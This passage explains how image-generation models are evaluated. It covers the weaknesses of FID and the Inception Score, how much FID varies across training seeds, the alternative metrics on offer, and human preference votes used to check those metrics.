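Extrapolation helped the FID and hurt the Inception Score, perhaps because the extrapolated Inception Score is noisier. Betzalel and colleagues recommend using several of the better metrics together and replacing Inception with CLIP. Their images came from a model trained on ImageNet, which probably suits Inception features, and they tested no GANs or diffusion models. The study is strong evidence for the FID over the Inception Score when the models are similar, but it doesn't show how well the FID works for comparing different families of models.

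The FID fails in a narrower range of cases than the Inception Score, but those cases are the comparisons researchers most want to make, between strong generators of different designs. Comparing diffusion models with GANs on ImageNet is a common example. The best ImageNet generators also now have lower FIDs than real photographs, so a further drop in FID may not mean that the images are better.

Small differences in FID are also unreliable because the score varies with the random seed used in training. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained several hundred copies of SiT, a generator related to diffusion models, on ImageNet. Retraining the model with a different seed changed the FID 3.2 times as much as generating new images from one trained model. Some seeds could reach a given FID with as little as half the computing that others needed. The researchers advise treating gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive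 and reporting an error bar over several training runs.

Despite this criticism, none of the available alternatives, which include CMMD, distances on DINOv2 features, FDr⁶, APEX and ZID, has replaced the FID. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) describes automatic metrics as still standard and the FID as the most popular, while listing studies that question the FID's link to visual quality.

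Human votes are the main check on all these metrics. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* collected 2,929 votes from 17 people, who saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity. Voters preferred the generators trained on the combined Fréchet target to the original versions in all three families that the researchers tested. Real photographs beat even the best of the generators, although its FID was better than theirs, at 0.77 against 1.68. FDr⁶ ranked the photographs ahead, as the voters did, with a score of 1.00 against 1.89 for the generator.

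The study used the three-network target, so the votes don't show how people would rate a generator trained on Inception features alone. It also had only seventeen voters. Nine images of a class are too few to show whether a generator misses part of the data or copies its training set, so the votes can't replace a measure of variety or a search for copies.
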